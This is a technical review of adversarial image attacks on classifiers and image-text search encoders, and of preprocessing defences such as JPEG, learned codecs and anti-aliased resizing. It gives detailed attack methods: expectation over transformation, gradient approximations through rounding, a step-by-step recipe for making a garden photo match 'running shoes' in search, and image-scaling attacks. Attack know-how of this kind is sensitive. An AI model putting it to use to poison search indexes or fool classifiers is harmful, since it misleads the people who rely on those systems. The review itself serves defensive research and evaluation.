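If incidental compression weakens attacks, an operator could compress images on purpose before classifying them. Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2017), in *Keeping the Bad Guys Out*, retrained a classifier on JPEGs at nine quality settings from 100 down to 20. Each of the nine resulting networks classified nine compressed copies of every image, giving 81 votes per image. DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that flips the label, reduced the original network's accuracy on a set of tiny photographs from 82.9% to 27.4%. Voting restored it to 82.7% without reducing accuracy on clean images.

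Recovery was less complete on a set of traffic signs, where the single-step attack had a budget four times as large. The vote raised accuracy there from 41.0% to 73.4%, compared with 98.6% on clean signs. Das and colleagues also found that JPEG at quality 100, which rounds very little, produced the steepest fall in DeepFool's success on the tiny photographs. They suspected chroma subsampling was the cause, which fits the later finding by Chudoba and colleagues that averaging colour can cause most of JPEG's damage at high quality.

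The team's next defence, *SHIELD* (Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues, 2018), added randomness. It compresses each 8 by 8 block at a quality drawn at random from 20, 40, 60 and 80, so that an attacker can't predict the result. The team reported that compression removed up to 98% of attacks by someone who had access to the network but did not know about the defence. That figure is for DeepFool, which again stops at the smallest perturbation that works.

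Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, tried five kinds of processing:

- averaging the classifier's predictions over 30 random crops
- reducing each colour value to 3 bits
- JPEG at quality 75
- dropping random pixels and rebuilding the smoothest picture that fits the rest
- "quilting", which replaces small patches of the picture with similar ones from a library of a million clean patches

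An ordinary classifier that labels 76% of clean images correctly got 40–60% of attacked images right after random cropping, and 30–40% after quilting or pixel dropping. Guo and colleagues then retrained the classifier on processed images, and quilting stopped 80–90% of attacks computed on the original classifier. Part of this gain came from the attacker having the wrong network. When they computed new attacks on the retrained networks, still leaving the processing out of the computation, JPEG and colour reduction became weak defences, and accuracy with the other three methods was at most about 50%.

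### Why the early defences fell

Guo and colleagues expected quilting and pixel dropping to resist attacks because both are random and neither offers a usable gradient. JPEG's rounding similarly erases most small changes, leaving gradient descent no direction to follow. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed that attackers can approximate the gradient. They ran the real processing but computed the gradient as though it had left the image unchanged. For random processing, they averaged the gradient over many draws, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT).

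With these two techniques, Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0% against the strongest of Guo and colleagues' defences, and every attacked image was classified under the label they had chosen. They did the same to a defence that randomly resized and padded each image. Its designers had reported 32.8% accuracy under the strongest attack they tried and had dismissed a stronger one as computationally impossible. The defence misclassified Athalye and colleagues' images in all ten random draws of the resizing and padding.

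SHIELD failed in the same way, as some of its own designers reported. In *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models*, Cornelius, Das and colleagues (2019) averaged the attack over the four quality settings, with a budget of 16/255 and 20 steps. SHIELD then classified only 17 of 1,000 images correctly and gave 643 the attacker's target label. Training its four networks separately from scratch, so that they had less in common, lowered targeted success from 64.3% to 48.9%.

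The defences had hidden the direction of the attack but had not removed the weakness. Processing that leaves a picture recognisable must preserve most of its broad structure, and an informed attacker can put the perturbation in that structure.

How much this matters for search depends on what the attacker knows. *Fast Test-Time Refinement for Robust Learned Image Compression* (2026) calls it unrealistic to test a defence only against attackers who are unaware of it, because the designs of standard compression formats are public. Someone attacking a search engine would be partly informed, because the JPEG standard and CLIP's preprocessing are public but Google's thumbnail settings are not. Athalye and colleagues note that quilting may be stronger when the attacker lacks its exact details. Their results show that processing can't be relied on against a fully informed attacker, but they don't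 establish how well a partly informed one would do.

### Compression that invents detail

The best current case for processing as a defence involves learned codecs, compression systems in which one neural network encodes the picture and another reconstructs it. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, argue that the realism of the reconstruction matters most. A codec trained only for accuracy tends to leave visible signs of compression. A realistic one fills in plausible texture, such as leaves on a tree, which may cover or replace what the attacker put there. Designers train such codecs to minimise

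$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{rate}} + \lambda D - \beta R$$

where the first term is the size of the compressed file and *D* is the difference from the original picture. *R* is realism, which rises as the statistics of the reconstructions approach those of natural images. Two of the codecs, MRIC and CRDR, let the user set β, so Räber and colleagues could change realism while keeping the same codec. They also tested HiFiC, a realistic relative of an older codec called Hyperprior, along with ELIC and JPEG, which have no high-realism setting.

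They placed each codec in front of a standard classifier and attacked the combination in up to six ways. The simplest attack used the classifier's gradient and ignored the codec. The others used knowledge of it:

- following the true gradient through the codec
- treating the codec as if it changed nothing
- training a separate network to imitate the codec and using that network's gradient
- pushing the codec to distort the picture as much as possible
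- taking the gradient from the same codec at a different realism setting

The table gives the classifier's percentage accuracy at a budget of 8/255. Without any codec it labels 80.6% of clean images correctly.

| Codec | Clean images | Attack that ignores the codec | Best informed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 70.3 | 60.8 | 0.2 |
| Hyperprior | 78.7 | 27.2 | 0.0 |
| HiFiC | 61.5 | 56.8 | 6.7 |
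| ELIC | 60.0 | 57.6 | 5.0 |
| MRIC, low realism | 52.8 | 49.4 | 12.2 |
| MRIC, high realism | 63.1 | 57.4 | 21.1 |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.0 | 44.1 | 8.6 |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.7 | 57.4 | 21.2 |

The middle column strongly supports the view that processing removes attacks that ignore it. When images passed through JPEG first, the classifier kept 86% of its clean accuracy against an attacker who ignored the compression, at a budget common in attacks on search, but almost none against an informed attacker. Raising the realism of MRIC or CRDR made the informed attack harder. Part of that gain comes from higher accuracy on clean images, but even as a share of clean accuracy, CRDR kept more at high realism (34%) than at low (19%).

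Earlier defences had looked strong only because their gradients were useless, so Räber and colleagues checked for the same problem. They raised the perturbation budget to 16/255 and the number of steps to 400. An attack with these settings should nearly always succeed, and one that fails is probably following a bad gradient. Accuracy fell to 1.3% with high-realism CRDR but stayed at 77.8% with Hyperprior. Replacing Hyperprior's gradient with random numbers hardly changed accuracy, which confirmed that the true gradient carried no useful signal. The attack through an imitation network then broke Hyperprior completely.

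They also mapped how the classifier's error changes around an attacked image, because a jagged error surface makes gradients misleading. The surface was about six times as uneven with CRDR as with the classifier alone, but slightly less uneven at high realism than at low. Realism therefore doesn't seem to work by making gradients misleading, although CRDR as a whole does this somewhat.

Repeated JPEG compression looked like a stronger defense than it was. When images went through 50 rounds of compression before reaching the classifier, an attack that followed the gradient through all 50 rounds left accuracy at 67.9%, but one that followed it through only one round cut accuracy to 7.1%.

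The resistance of realistic codecs also shrinks with effort. Most of Räber and colleagues' attacks through the true gradient took only ten steps. In a separate test on 5,000 images, they let the attack on high-realism CRDR run longer:

| Steps | Accuracy at 4/255 | Accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36.1% | 24.4% |
| 50 | 23.3% | 10.9% |
| 100 | 20.8% | 8.9% |
| 400 | 19.2% | 6.5% |

At 4/255 the decline had almost levelled off, which suggests some resistance to small perturbations. Little of that resistance remained at 8/255, and Zhang and colleagues' attacks on search used 1,000 steps at twice that budget. Search is easier to defend in one respect, because a planted image has to match particular queries, while the attacks by Räber and colleagues succeeded with any wrong label. Räber and colleagues left out diffusion-based codecs, which produce the most realistic pictures, because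 attacking them at scale would have taken too much computing.

### What the extra step would cost

A search engine that adopted such a codec would have to run it on every image it indexes and every image a user submits. Räber and colleagues report that CRDR takes 1.5 seconds per 100 images on a consumer graphics card, against 0.5 seconds for the classifier, so running both takes four times as long as running the classifier alone. At that speed, CRDR would take about 2.8 years to process the 5.8 billion images of LAION-5B on one card, or roughly a day on a thousand cards, which a large company could afford.

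Diffusion-based cleaning uses an image generator to redraw each picture. One such method needs more than an hour per 100 images, or over 6,600 card-years for the same collection. A reduced version of it also failed to stop a determined attacker in a small test on 64 images, where Räber and colleagues brought accuracy down to about 20% at 8/255.

Lost accuracy is a harder problem than computing time because it affects every clean image, and few images are attacks. In Räber and colleagues' tests, JPEG lowered classification accuracy on clean images by about 10 points and high-realism CRDR by about 19. Input transformations also reduced retrieval performance by 14.1% in one measurement. Retraining the network on processed images can recover some accuracy. After retraining, Guo and colleagues' classifier reached 70% on clean quilted images, still 6 points below the ordinary classifier on unprocessed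 images. A search engine that retrained its encoder would also have to recompute every stored embedding.

An operator could instead train the network on adversarial images, which makes it harder to fool without any preprocessing. Räber and colleagues put CRDR in front of eleven classifiers that others had already hardened, most of them by such training. Accuracy fell for all eleven, on clean images and at every attack budget. For one of the strongest, accuracy fell from 79.0% to 77.1% on clean images and from 49.4% to 41.7% under attack with a budget of 8/255.

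## The view that attackers can optimise through the processing

The preprocessing defences of 2017 and 2018 failed once attackers included them when optimising the perturbation. This suggests that, in general, an attacker who can simulate a processing step can optimise a perturbation to work after it. If so, low survival rates apply to attackers who ignored the pipeline and are a poor guide to the results of attackers who planned for it.

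An attacker can easily simulate most of an ingestion pipeline with public code, but the settings vary between websites and JPEG's rounding has no useful gradient.

### Averaging over random processing

Expectation over transformation (EOT), the method that defeated the randomised defences, deals with varying settings. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, developed it for pictures and objects that a camera sees from changing positions. Their attack looks for the altered image *x′* that achieves

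$$\arg\max_{x'}\; \Big(\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\log P(y\mid t(x'))\big] \;-\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[d(t(x'),\,t(x))\big]\Big)$$

Here *x* is the original image and *t* is one transformation, such as a rotation by 10 degrees with a little noise. *T* is the distribution from which the attacker draws transformations, and 𝔼 is the average over those draws. *P* is the probability that the classifier gives the transformed image the target label *y*. The distance *d* measures how different the altered and original images look after the same transformation, and λ sets how heavily that difference counts against the attack.

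An attack on search can replace the label probability with cosine similarity and the distance penalty with a fixed budget:

$$\max_{|\delta_i|\le\epsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\cos\big(f(t(x+\delta)),\,c\big)\big]$$

The perturbation is δ, the encoder *f* and the target embedding *c*. Suppose an attacker wants a 1,024 by 768 photograph of a garden to match "running shoes", and has encoded those words to get *c*. One step of the attack then goes as follows:

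1. Draw several processing chains at random. One might be JPEG at quality 82 followed by CLIP's shrinking and cropping. Another might trim the edges first and use quality 95.
2. Run the perturbed photograph through each chain, encode the results and compute each one's cosine similarity to *c*.
3. Work backwards from each similarity, through the encoder and the processing, to a gradient for every pixel value of the full-size photograph.
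4. Average the gradients and update the pixel values within the budget, as in the ordinary attack.

The attacker draws new processing chains for the next step. Averaging the gradients across chains is valid because, as Athalye, Carlini and Wagner note, the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients. The gradients can differ in sign from chain to chain. If four draws give gradients of +3, +2, +1 and −4 for one pixel value, the average is +0.5, so the attacker raises the value even though this lowers the similarity under the fourth chain.

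When the attacker computes gradients back through a resizer that averages about 21 pixels into one, all 21 receive the same gradient, so the attack changes them together. This produces broad patches of change that survive shrinking, which the attacker does not have to design. Pixels that a crop removes receive no gradient from that draw, so the attack does not alter margins that every draw cuts off.

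Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues tested EOT on 1,000 photographs, each with a randomly chosen target label. They randomly rescaled each picture to between 0.9 and 1.4 times its size, rotated it by up to 22.5 degrees, moved it, changed its brightness and added noise. The classifier gave the target label to 96.4% of the processed versions, compared with 0.01% for unaltered photographs. This measure is stricter than the destruction rate, but the attack had no fixed pixel budget, so the figure cannot be compared directly with results at 8/255.

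The method also worked when the team modelled the printer's colour errors and the lighting only roughly. They 3D-printed a toy turtle with an adversarial surface pattern, and a classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs taken from many positions. For a baseball designed to be classified as an espresso, the attack succeeded in 59 of 100 photographs.

### Getting a gradient through rounding

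The transformations in the photograph tests make each new pixel a weighted sum of old pixels plus a constant, so their gradients are exact. JPEG's rounding, however, has a slope of zero almost everywhere. With a step of 16, for example, raising the earlier coefficient of 55 to 55.5 moves it from 3.44 steps to 3.47, and both round to 3. The gradient of the whole chain is the product of the slopes of its stages, so a zero at one stage makes the whole gradient zero. When Fardin and colleagues computed gradients through ordinary JPEG, every pixel's gradient was exactly 0.

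Shin and Song (2017), in *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images*, replaced rounding with a similar function that does have a slope:

$$\lfloor z \rceil_{\text{approx}} = \lfloor z \rceil + \big(z - \lfloor z \rceil\big)^3$$

Here *z* is the coefficient divided by its step, and the brackets mean rounding to the nearest integer. For 3.44 the formula gives about 3.08 instead of 3, and it never differs from true rounding by more than 0.125. Its slope is three times the squared distance to the nearest integer, so it rises from 0 at an integer to 0.75 halfway between two.

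This shape suits smooth parts of a photograph, where most fine-pattern coefficients are close to zero. Their slopes are tiny, which steers the attack away from changes that JPEG would erase. But if a picture has already been through JPEG with the same table, its coefficients start on whole multiples of their steps, so the attack begins with almost no gradient.

*Generating Robust Adversarial Examples against Online Social Networks (OSNs)* (2023) uses a learned simulator of social platforms that includes a JPEG step, and compares this cubic formula with a sum of sine waves. Adding more waves brings the sum closer to true rounding, but true rounding has no usable slope, so a closer match does not guarantee a better gradient.

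The straight-through estimator is a simpler method that rounds exactly when computing the compressed image but treats rounding as having a slope of 1 when computing the gradient. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes this as letting the gradient flow through as if the step had changed nothing, and cites JPEG as a case where this works because compression alters an image only slightly. The slope of 1 is right on average in textured areas, where small changes to a coefficient occasionally make its rounded value jump, and these jumps average out to the size of the changes, but it is wrong for coefficients near zero in smooth areas, where small changes have no effect.

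Backward-pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) is the general form of the technique that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used against the preprocessing defences. On the way back, the attacker can replace the real step with any similar function that has a usable gradient. For JPEG they chose the identity function, which leaves its input unchanged:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x = g(\hat{x})}$$

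Here *g* is the real compression and decompression, and $\hat{x}$ is the current image. The attacker computes the encoder's gradient at the compressed image and applies it to the uncompressed one. Each step goes in a slightly wrong direction, so the attack often needs more steps. Running the real compression forwards matters, judging by tests that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner ran on two other defences. Using the substitute in both directions made the attack many times less effective against one and useless against the other. Shin and Song used their formula in both directions and still succeeded against a real JPEG encoder, presumably because the formula stays so close to true rounding.

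BPDA remains in common use. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) calls it a popular attack on defences that redraw the image with a diffusion model, where computing the exact gradient takes too much time and memory.

### A worked example with two frequencies

A small calculation shows how optimising through the processing changes a perturbation. Suppose an encoder's score is 3 times the strength of a low-frequency pattern plus 4 times the strength of a high-frequency one. The perturbation has a total length of 1, so the squares of the two strengths add up to 1. Processing deletes the high-frequency pattern three times in four and always leaves the low-frequency one unchanged.

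The plain attack sets its strengths in proportion to the weights, which are 3 for the low frequency and 4 for the high frequency, giving strengths of 0.6 and 0.8. The expectation over transformation (EOT) attack uses the average weights after processing. The high frequency survives a quarter of the time, so its weight falls from 4 to 1, while the low frequency's weight stays at 3. The best strengths are then 3/√10 and 1/√10, or about 0.95 and 0.32.

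| Attack | Low | High | Score if high survives | Score if high is deleted | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.60 | 0.80 | 5.00 | 1.80 | 2.60 |
| EOT | 0.95 | 0.32 | 4.11 | 2.85 | 3.16 |
| Low frequency only | 1.00 | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

The plain attack puts 64% of its energy into high frequencies, compared with 10% for EOT. EOT's score is 58% higher than the plain attack's after the high frequencies are deleted, but 18% lower when nothing is deleted. To gain this robustness, an attacker must either accept the lower score on the unprocessed image or make the EOT perturbation 22% longer to bring the score back to 5.

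An attack with a higher average score can still succeed less often. If the image needs a score of 2.5 to become the top result, the plain attack succeeds a quarter of the time and the EOT attack succeeds every time. If it needs 4.5, the plain attack still succeeds a quarter of the time, but the EOT attack never does. Where many genuine images in an index match the query well, an attacker might do better to use the plain attack and hope the processing is light.

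The example also shows why the attacker should draw new transformations at every step. With four fixed draws, there is a 32% chance that all four delete the high frequency. The attack would then put the whole perturbation into the low frequency and score 3 instead of the possible 4.11.

The choice of gradient matters too. An attacker who treated deletion as the identity in the backward pass would compute weights of 3 and 4 at every step and end up with the plain attack. Real encoders are not simple weighted sums, so computing the gradient at the processed image adds information, and the identity works well in practice. But it does not directly discourage using the perturbation budget on patterns that JPEG removes. The straight-through estimator has the same limitation, because JPEG divides by the quantisation step before rounding and multiplies by it afterwards, and the two cancel in the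 gradient. Fardin and colleagues expect their version to move energy into the frequencies that survive, but its backward pass treats all 64 coefficients of a block alike, so the cubic formula is better suited to this.

### Attacks on several JPEG settings at once

Shin and Song tested their formula on a standard classifier and 1,000 photographs. Each attack took ten steps towards one target label out of 1,000. Some attacks optimised for a single quality factor, and others combined the uncompressed image with versions compressed at qualities 75, 50 and 25. The combined attacks gave the most weight to whichever version was currently furthest from fooling the classifier, rather than weighting all four equally. The table gives the percentage of images that received the target label.

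| Budget | Attack optimised for | No JPEG | Quality 75 | Quality 50 | Quality 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7/255 | No JPEG | 99.2 | 9.6 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 7/255 | Quality 25 | 1.3 | 3.3 | 14.2 | 64.5 |
| 7/255 | All four | 97.2 | 90.5 | 84.2 | 69.1 |
| 9/255 | No JPEG | 98.3 | 25.5 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| 9/255 | Quality 75 | 72.3 | 94.6 | 6.0 | 0.7 |
| 9/255 | All four | 98.5 | 96.3 | 93.4 | 82.9 |

The rows for attacks that ignored JPEG support the view that compression removes most attacks, at least when the attacker needs one particular label. The combined rows show that little of that protection remains against an attacker who plans for compression. Shin and Song's headline 691-fold improvement, at quality 25 and a budget of 7/255, is so large because the plain attack worked on only about one image in 1,000.

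Attacks built for a single compression setting worked poorly at other settings. The one built for quality 25 succeeded on 1.3% of uncompressed images, and the one built for quality 75 lost nearly all its effectiveness at quality 50. An attacker who simulates the wrong setting can therefore do worse than one who simulates nothing. The combined attack avoided this problem, but it was tested only on the four conditions it was trained on, so the table doesn't show how it would do at quality 60 or 90.

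At these budgets, hardening the attack took little extra perturbation. The combined perturbations were 12–13% larger overall, with the same maximum change per pixel. The trade-off was clearer at 1/255, where a perturbation is too small to satisfy every condition fully. In a test at that budget that counted any wrong label as a success, the plain attack cut accuracy on uncompressed images to 1.6%, and the combined attack cut it only to 9.1%. After compression at quality 25, the combined attack left accuracy at 27.9%, while an attack built for that quality alone cut it to 12.9%.

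### The main test on image-text encoders

A search attack has to move an embedding towards a chosen text. *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (Zhang, Jha and colleagues, 2023) reports the most relevant JPEG test of this kind of attack. The test targeted ImageBind and AudioCLIP, another encoder for images, text and sound. Each of 100 photographs was given a random target label, with a budget of 16/255 and 200 steps. An attack succeeded if the target label's text embedding was closer to the image than any other label's. This resembles a small search that uses an image to find the best-matching caption.

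They then added a differentiable version of JPEG, similar to Shin and Song's, to the optimisation. The table gives each encoder's success rate, followed by the average cosine similarity to the target label.

| Attack and processing | ImageBind | AudioCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, unprocessed | 100% (0.77) | 100% (0.50) |
| Plain, after JPEG | 5% (0.17) | 27% (0.07) |
| Hardened, unprocessed | 72% (0.36) | 98% (0.23) |
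| Hardened, after JPEG | 88% (0.40) | 94% (0.21) |

JPEG compression removed most of the plain attacks, and including JPEG in the optimisation restored most of the success. The totals give only a lower limit on the survival rate, because they don't show which images succeeded both before and after compression. For ImageBind, 72% succeeded before and 88% after, so at least 60% succeeded both times and the survival rate was at least 83%. The same reasoning gives at least 94% for AudioCLIP.

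The hardened attack on ImageBind worked better on compressed images than on uncompressed ones. Shin and Song had found the same effect, and the toy example shows a milder form of it. An attacker who expects some copies to arrive uncompressed would have to optimise for those too.

Hardening also cut the similarity to the target from 0.77 to 0.36 on unprocessed images with ImageBind. This loss may matter less than its size suggests, because photographs and their correct labels average only about 0.29 in ImageBind and 0.14 in AudioCLIP. Even the weakened attacks therefore matched their targets better than an ordinary photograph matches its label. In a large index, however, a planted image has to beat the best genuine matches for a query, which will score above that average. Success rates in a labelling test may therefore overstate how often a hardened image would come first in search.

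Similarity to the target is an imperfect predictor of an attack's success. After JPEG compression, the plain attacks on AudioCLIP had an average similarity of 0.07 to their targets, no higher than that of unaltered photographs, yet 27% of them succeeded. The perturbation may have moved the image away from competing labels, or a few attacks may have kept a high similarity that the average hides.

Zhang, Jha and colleagues also compared each image's embedding with that of a transformed copy. They proposed this as a way to detect attacks, since blurring or tilting an ordinary photograph should hardly change its embedding. The figures are average cosine similarities for ImageBind.

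| Transformation | Clean image | Plain attack | Attack hardened against JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 0.88 | 0.23 | 0.73 |
| Blur | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| Random shift, rotation or scaling | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| Colour change | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Mirror image | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.87 |

The plain attacks stand out clearly and the hardened ones much less so. Hardening against JPEG alone also made the embeddings steadier under blur and rotation, which fits the idea that the attack had moved into coarser patterns. Part of the steadiness, though, is because the hardened attacks had moved the embeddings less far towards the target, and an image whose embedding is still close to its original behaves more like an ordinary photograph.

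The experiment is a limited guide to what happens on the web. Zhang, Jha and colleagues do not give the JPEG quality factor, and their optimisation simulated JPEG without resizing or repeated compression. They tested hardening only at 16/255, so the experiment does not show how small a hardened perturbation can be. Without JPEG, attacks on both encoders succeeded every time at 4/255. They stopped the optimisation after 200 steps to avoid overfitting, although their main experiments ran for 7,500. Their concern about overfitting recalls Kurakin and colleagues' finding that very confident attacks can be more fragile.

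### Placing the perturbation in low and middle frequencies

An attacker can also skip the simulation and confine the perturbation to frequencies that processing usually leaves alone. For example, the attacker can convert the perturbation into JPEG's 64 wave patterns after every step, set the finest ones to zero and convert back. This needs no random draws and no gradient through rounding. It corresponds to the last row of the two-frequency example, where the attack scores 3 whether or not the high frequency survives. EOT scored higher on average in that example because it kept some of the high frequency, which sometimes survives.

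People who want to protect their own photographs have developed several such methods. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveys perturbations that stop face-recognition services from matching a picture to a person. Early versions used faint pixel noise that had to survive JPEG recompression and sometimes face restoration, in which a network rebuilds a clean face from a degraded picture. Three later methods, APF (2020), Low-Mid AP (2023) and BFR-Obfuscation (2024), moved the perturbation into frequency bands that better withstand processing. Two others, ADAF and IFPC-GA, put more of the allowed change in the parts of the picture where it is likely to last.

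Hiding a face from a recognition service is similar to hiding an image from search, so the approach should carry over. The survey gives no survival rates for these methods, so it is harder to judge how well the approach works. It also warns that different teams test such filters with different models, data and preprocessing, and that most protections have been tested only against opponents who did not adapt to them. Developers have moved to lower frequencies because they think the signal is safest there, but this does not establish how much of it survives.

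Restricting the frequencies weakens the attack by an amount that is easy to estimate. If the attacker keeps the 16 coarsest of the 64 patterns and the encoder responds equally to all 64, the usable gradient has a quarter of its former energy and so half its former length. A perturbation of the same total size then moves the score half as far. Encoders don't respond equally to all frequencies, so the real loss could be larger or smaller.

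The frequency band that survives also depends on the pipeline. Shrinking a picture from 1,024 to 224 pixels removes most of the middle frequencies that JPEG at quality 82 preserves, so an attacker who chose the band for JPEG alone would lose much of the perturbation to resizing. Optimising through the whole chain finds the right band automatically, if the attacker has modelled the chain correctly.

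### Where the approach runs into trouble

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues state that EOT gives no guarantee for transformations outside the chosen distribution. How much an attack weakens depends on which transformations the attacker left out. Shin and Song's attacks optimised for a single JPEG quality factor collapsed at other settings, while the printed turtle kept working under real lighting that the simulation had only approximated. Optimising over a wide but inaccurate distribution therefore seems safer for the attacker than optimising over a narrow but exact one. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner similarly argued that the designers of the random resizing and padding defence had failed to break it because their attack overfitted to a few fixed patterns.

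The attacker also has to choose the distribution before releasing the image. Zhang, Chen and colleagues stress this problem for protective perturbations, since the owner commits to a pattern at upload and whoever processes the picture later can change the procedure. A search engine that alters its thumbnails or replaces its encoder can likewise undo the attack in a planted image without its operators noticing. Attackers rarely know even the original settings exactly, and guessing them can make the attack less effective.

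Widening the distribution of transformations makes gradients conflict, because a pixel change that helps under one crop can hurt under another, and the two effects cancel in the average. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues found that wider distributions generally require larger perturbations, so a pattern that only has to tolerate rotation can be fainter than one that also has to tolerate shifting and rescaling. Their simulated 3D objects, which had to work from every angle, received the target label 83.4% of the time, compared with 96.4% for flat pictures, and some objects did far worse than that average. If processing replaces every pixel with a random value, no perturbation can survive.

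Heavy compression also makes the gradients noisy. Fardin and colleagues optimise perturbations that protect face photographs from being used to train image generators. They found that starting at JPEG quality 50 made the optimisation unstable, so they began at 95 and lowered the minimum to 50 over the first half of the 200 steps. According to their listed probabilities, 85% of the random draws included JPEG. They report that 91.3% of the protection survived compression at a perturbation budget of 8/255. That figure comes from four images and is based on a generator's training loss, not on the pictures it would later produce. They describe their work as the first to make perturbations robust to JPEG in this way, although Shin and Song had done so nine years earlier.

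The extra computation is a weaker obstacle. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues averaged over 40 views per step for their 3D objects, while Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that 10 draws were enough against one randomised defence. Zhang, Suya and colleagues used 1,000 steps in their search attacks, which at those rates would require 10,000 to 40,000 passes through the encoder. At the speed that Räber and colleagues measured for a standard classifier on a consumer graphics card, the forward passes would take between 50 and 200 seconds, and the backward passes perhaps twice as long. An attacker does this computation once for each planted image, whereas a search engine has to run a defensive codec on every image it indexes. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner argue that a defence adds no robustness if it only makes an attack ten times slower.

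Visibility is a harder problem to solve. People hardly notice fine patterns, which makes them the best place to hide a perturbation, but JPEG rounds them coarsely for the same reason. An attack that has to survive compression must therefore rely less on fine patterns and more on those that JPEG preserves because people can see them. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues acknowledge that some of their robust images had noticeable changes, though the original subject stayed recognisable. Fardin and colleagues' protected photographs differed from the originals by about 6 levels per colour value on average, close to the allowed maximum of 8. Shrinking the picture does little to hide such a pattern, because whatever reaches the encoder through a thumbnail is also in the thumbnail that people see in search results.

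## The view that processing can trigger or strengthen an attack

Some attackers optimise an image to survive processing, but other attacks need the processing to work. The uploaded file seems harmless at full size and misleads the encoder only after software has shrunk or compressed it. The evidence is strongest for attacks that exploit one kind of resizing, which has a known fix. The broader claim that compression strengthens attacks rests mostly on evidence from perturbations added after compression, but an uploaded image is usually compressed after the perturbation is added.

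### How a resizer can reveal a hidden picture

*Seeing is Not Believing* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) presents a picture that people see as a sheep but that turns into a wolf when a program shrinks it. This image-scaling attack exploits the resizing step, and the neural network correctly recognises the wolf it receives. The attacker therefore needs no access to the neural network, but has to know the resizing method and output size.

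The attack works on resizers that skip anti-aliasing. When a bilinear filter of fixed width shrinks a picture from 1,024 to 224 pixels on a side, it reads at most four of every 21 pixels, roughly a fifth of the picture, and ignores the rest. Whoever controls that fifth controls the small picture. Xiao and colleagues find the necessary changes by solving

$$\min_{\Delta}\ \|\Delta\|_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\mathrm{scale}(S+\Delta)-T\|_\infty \le \tau$$

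Here *S* is the full-size picture meant for people, Δ is the change to it, and *T* is the small picture meant for the network. The attacker looks for the smallest change that brings every value of the shrunken picture within τ of *T*, while keeping all pixel values between 0 and 255. Xiao and colleagues set τ to 1% of the full range, or about 2.5 levels. Resizing is a fixed weighted sum, so standard optimisation software can solve the problem without a neural network.

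For a single new pixel that has to change by *d*, the smallest change to each old pixel *i* is

$$\delta_i = \frac{d\,w_i}{\sum_j w_j^2}$$

where *w* is the weight that the resizer gives an old pixel. Pixels with zero weight stay as they are. Suppose a patch of 21 pixels has a brightness of 200 and the hidden picture needs a value of 50 there. If the resizer gives four pixels a weight of ¼ each, those four have to drop by 150 levels and the other 17 don't change. The patch as a whole darkens by only 29 levels, in the form of fine specks. If the resizer averages all 21 pixels, every one of them has to drop by 150, and anyone looking at the full-size picture sees the dark patch.

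Changes of 150 levels are far outside the usual budgets. With a budget of 8/255, a bilinear resizer can't reveal a new picture, because averaging changes of at most 8 levels can't produce a change larger than 8. The resizer can still help an attacker hide an ordinary perturbation. The attacker could compute the perturbation at 224 pixels and write it only into the one-fifth of the pixels that the resizer reads. The encoder would receive it at full strength, while the perturbation in the full-size file would have about a fifth of the energy of one that covered every pixel.

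### When the attack is possible

Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, traced the weakness to two quantities. One is the scaling ratio β, the number of times the picture shrinks in each direction. The other is the kernel width σ, the number of old pixels that the resizer's filter spans. The share of pixels that the resizer reads is at most

$$r \le \frac{\sigma_h\,\sigma_v}{\beta_h\,\beta_v}$$

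with *h* for the horizontal and *v* for the vertical direction. The resizer skips pixels once the ratio exceeds the kernel width. An attacker can't change the kernel width but can raise the ratio by uploading a larger picture. For the phone photograph in the earlier example, which shrinks 13.5 times, a fixed bilinear filter reads only about 2% of the pixels.

Quiring and colleagues read the source code of three libraries to find their kernel widths. Putting these widths into the formula gives the share of pixels that each method reads when a picture shrinks from 1,024 to 224 pixels. Pillow is the current version of the Python library PIL.

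| Method | OpenCV and TensorFlow: width | Share read | Pillow: width | Share read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | 5% | 1 | 5% |
| Bilinear | 2 | 19% | 2β | all |
| Bicubic | 4 | 77% | 4β | all |
| Area averaging | β | all | β | all |

They then attacked all of these resizers except area averaging, using 600 photographs, each paired with a hidden picture of a different class. The classifier recognised the hidden picture in nearly every case, whichever library did the resizing. The lowest rate was 87%, for Pillow's bilinear method.

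Hiding the embedded picture from people was harder. Quiring and colleagues showed attack images to 36 people and asked what they could see. For OpenCV and TensorFlow, most attack images went unnoticed once the ratio of original to reduced side length exceeded 5. For Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods, the participants spotted the embedded picture every time. Reducing an image from 1,024 to 224 pixels gives a ratio of 4.6, which is near the point where concealment starts to work well for OpenCV and TensorFlow, so an attacker would do better with a larger original image.

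### The fix and the evidence for it

The fix is to widen the filter as the scaling ratio increases, either by area averaging or by ordinary anti-aliasing. With area averaging, each pixel in the small picture is the average of a block of pixels in the large one, so a hidden picture must also be present in the large one.

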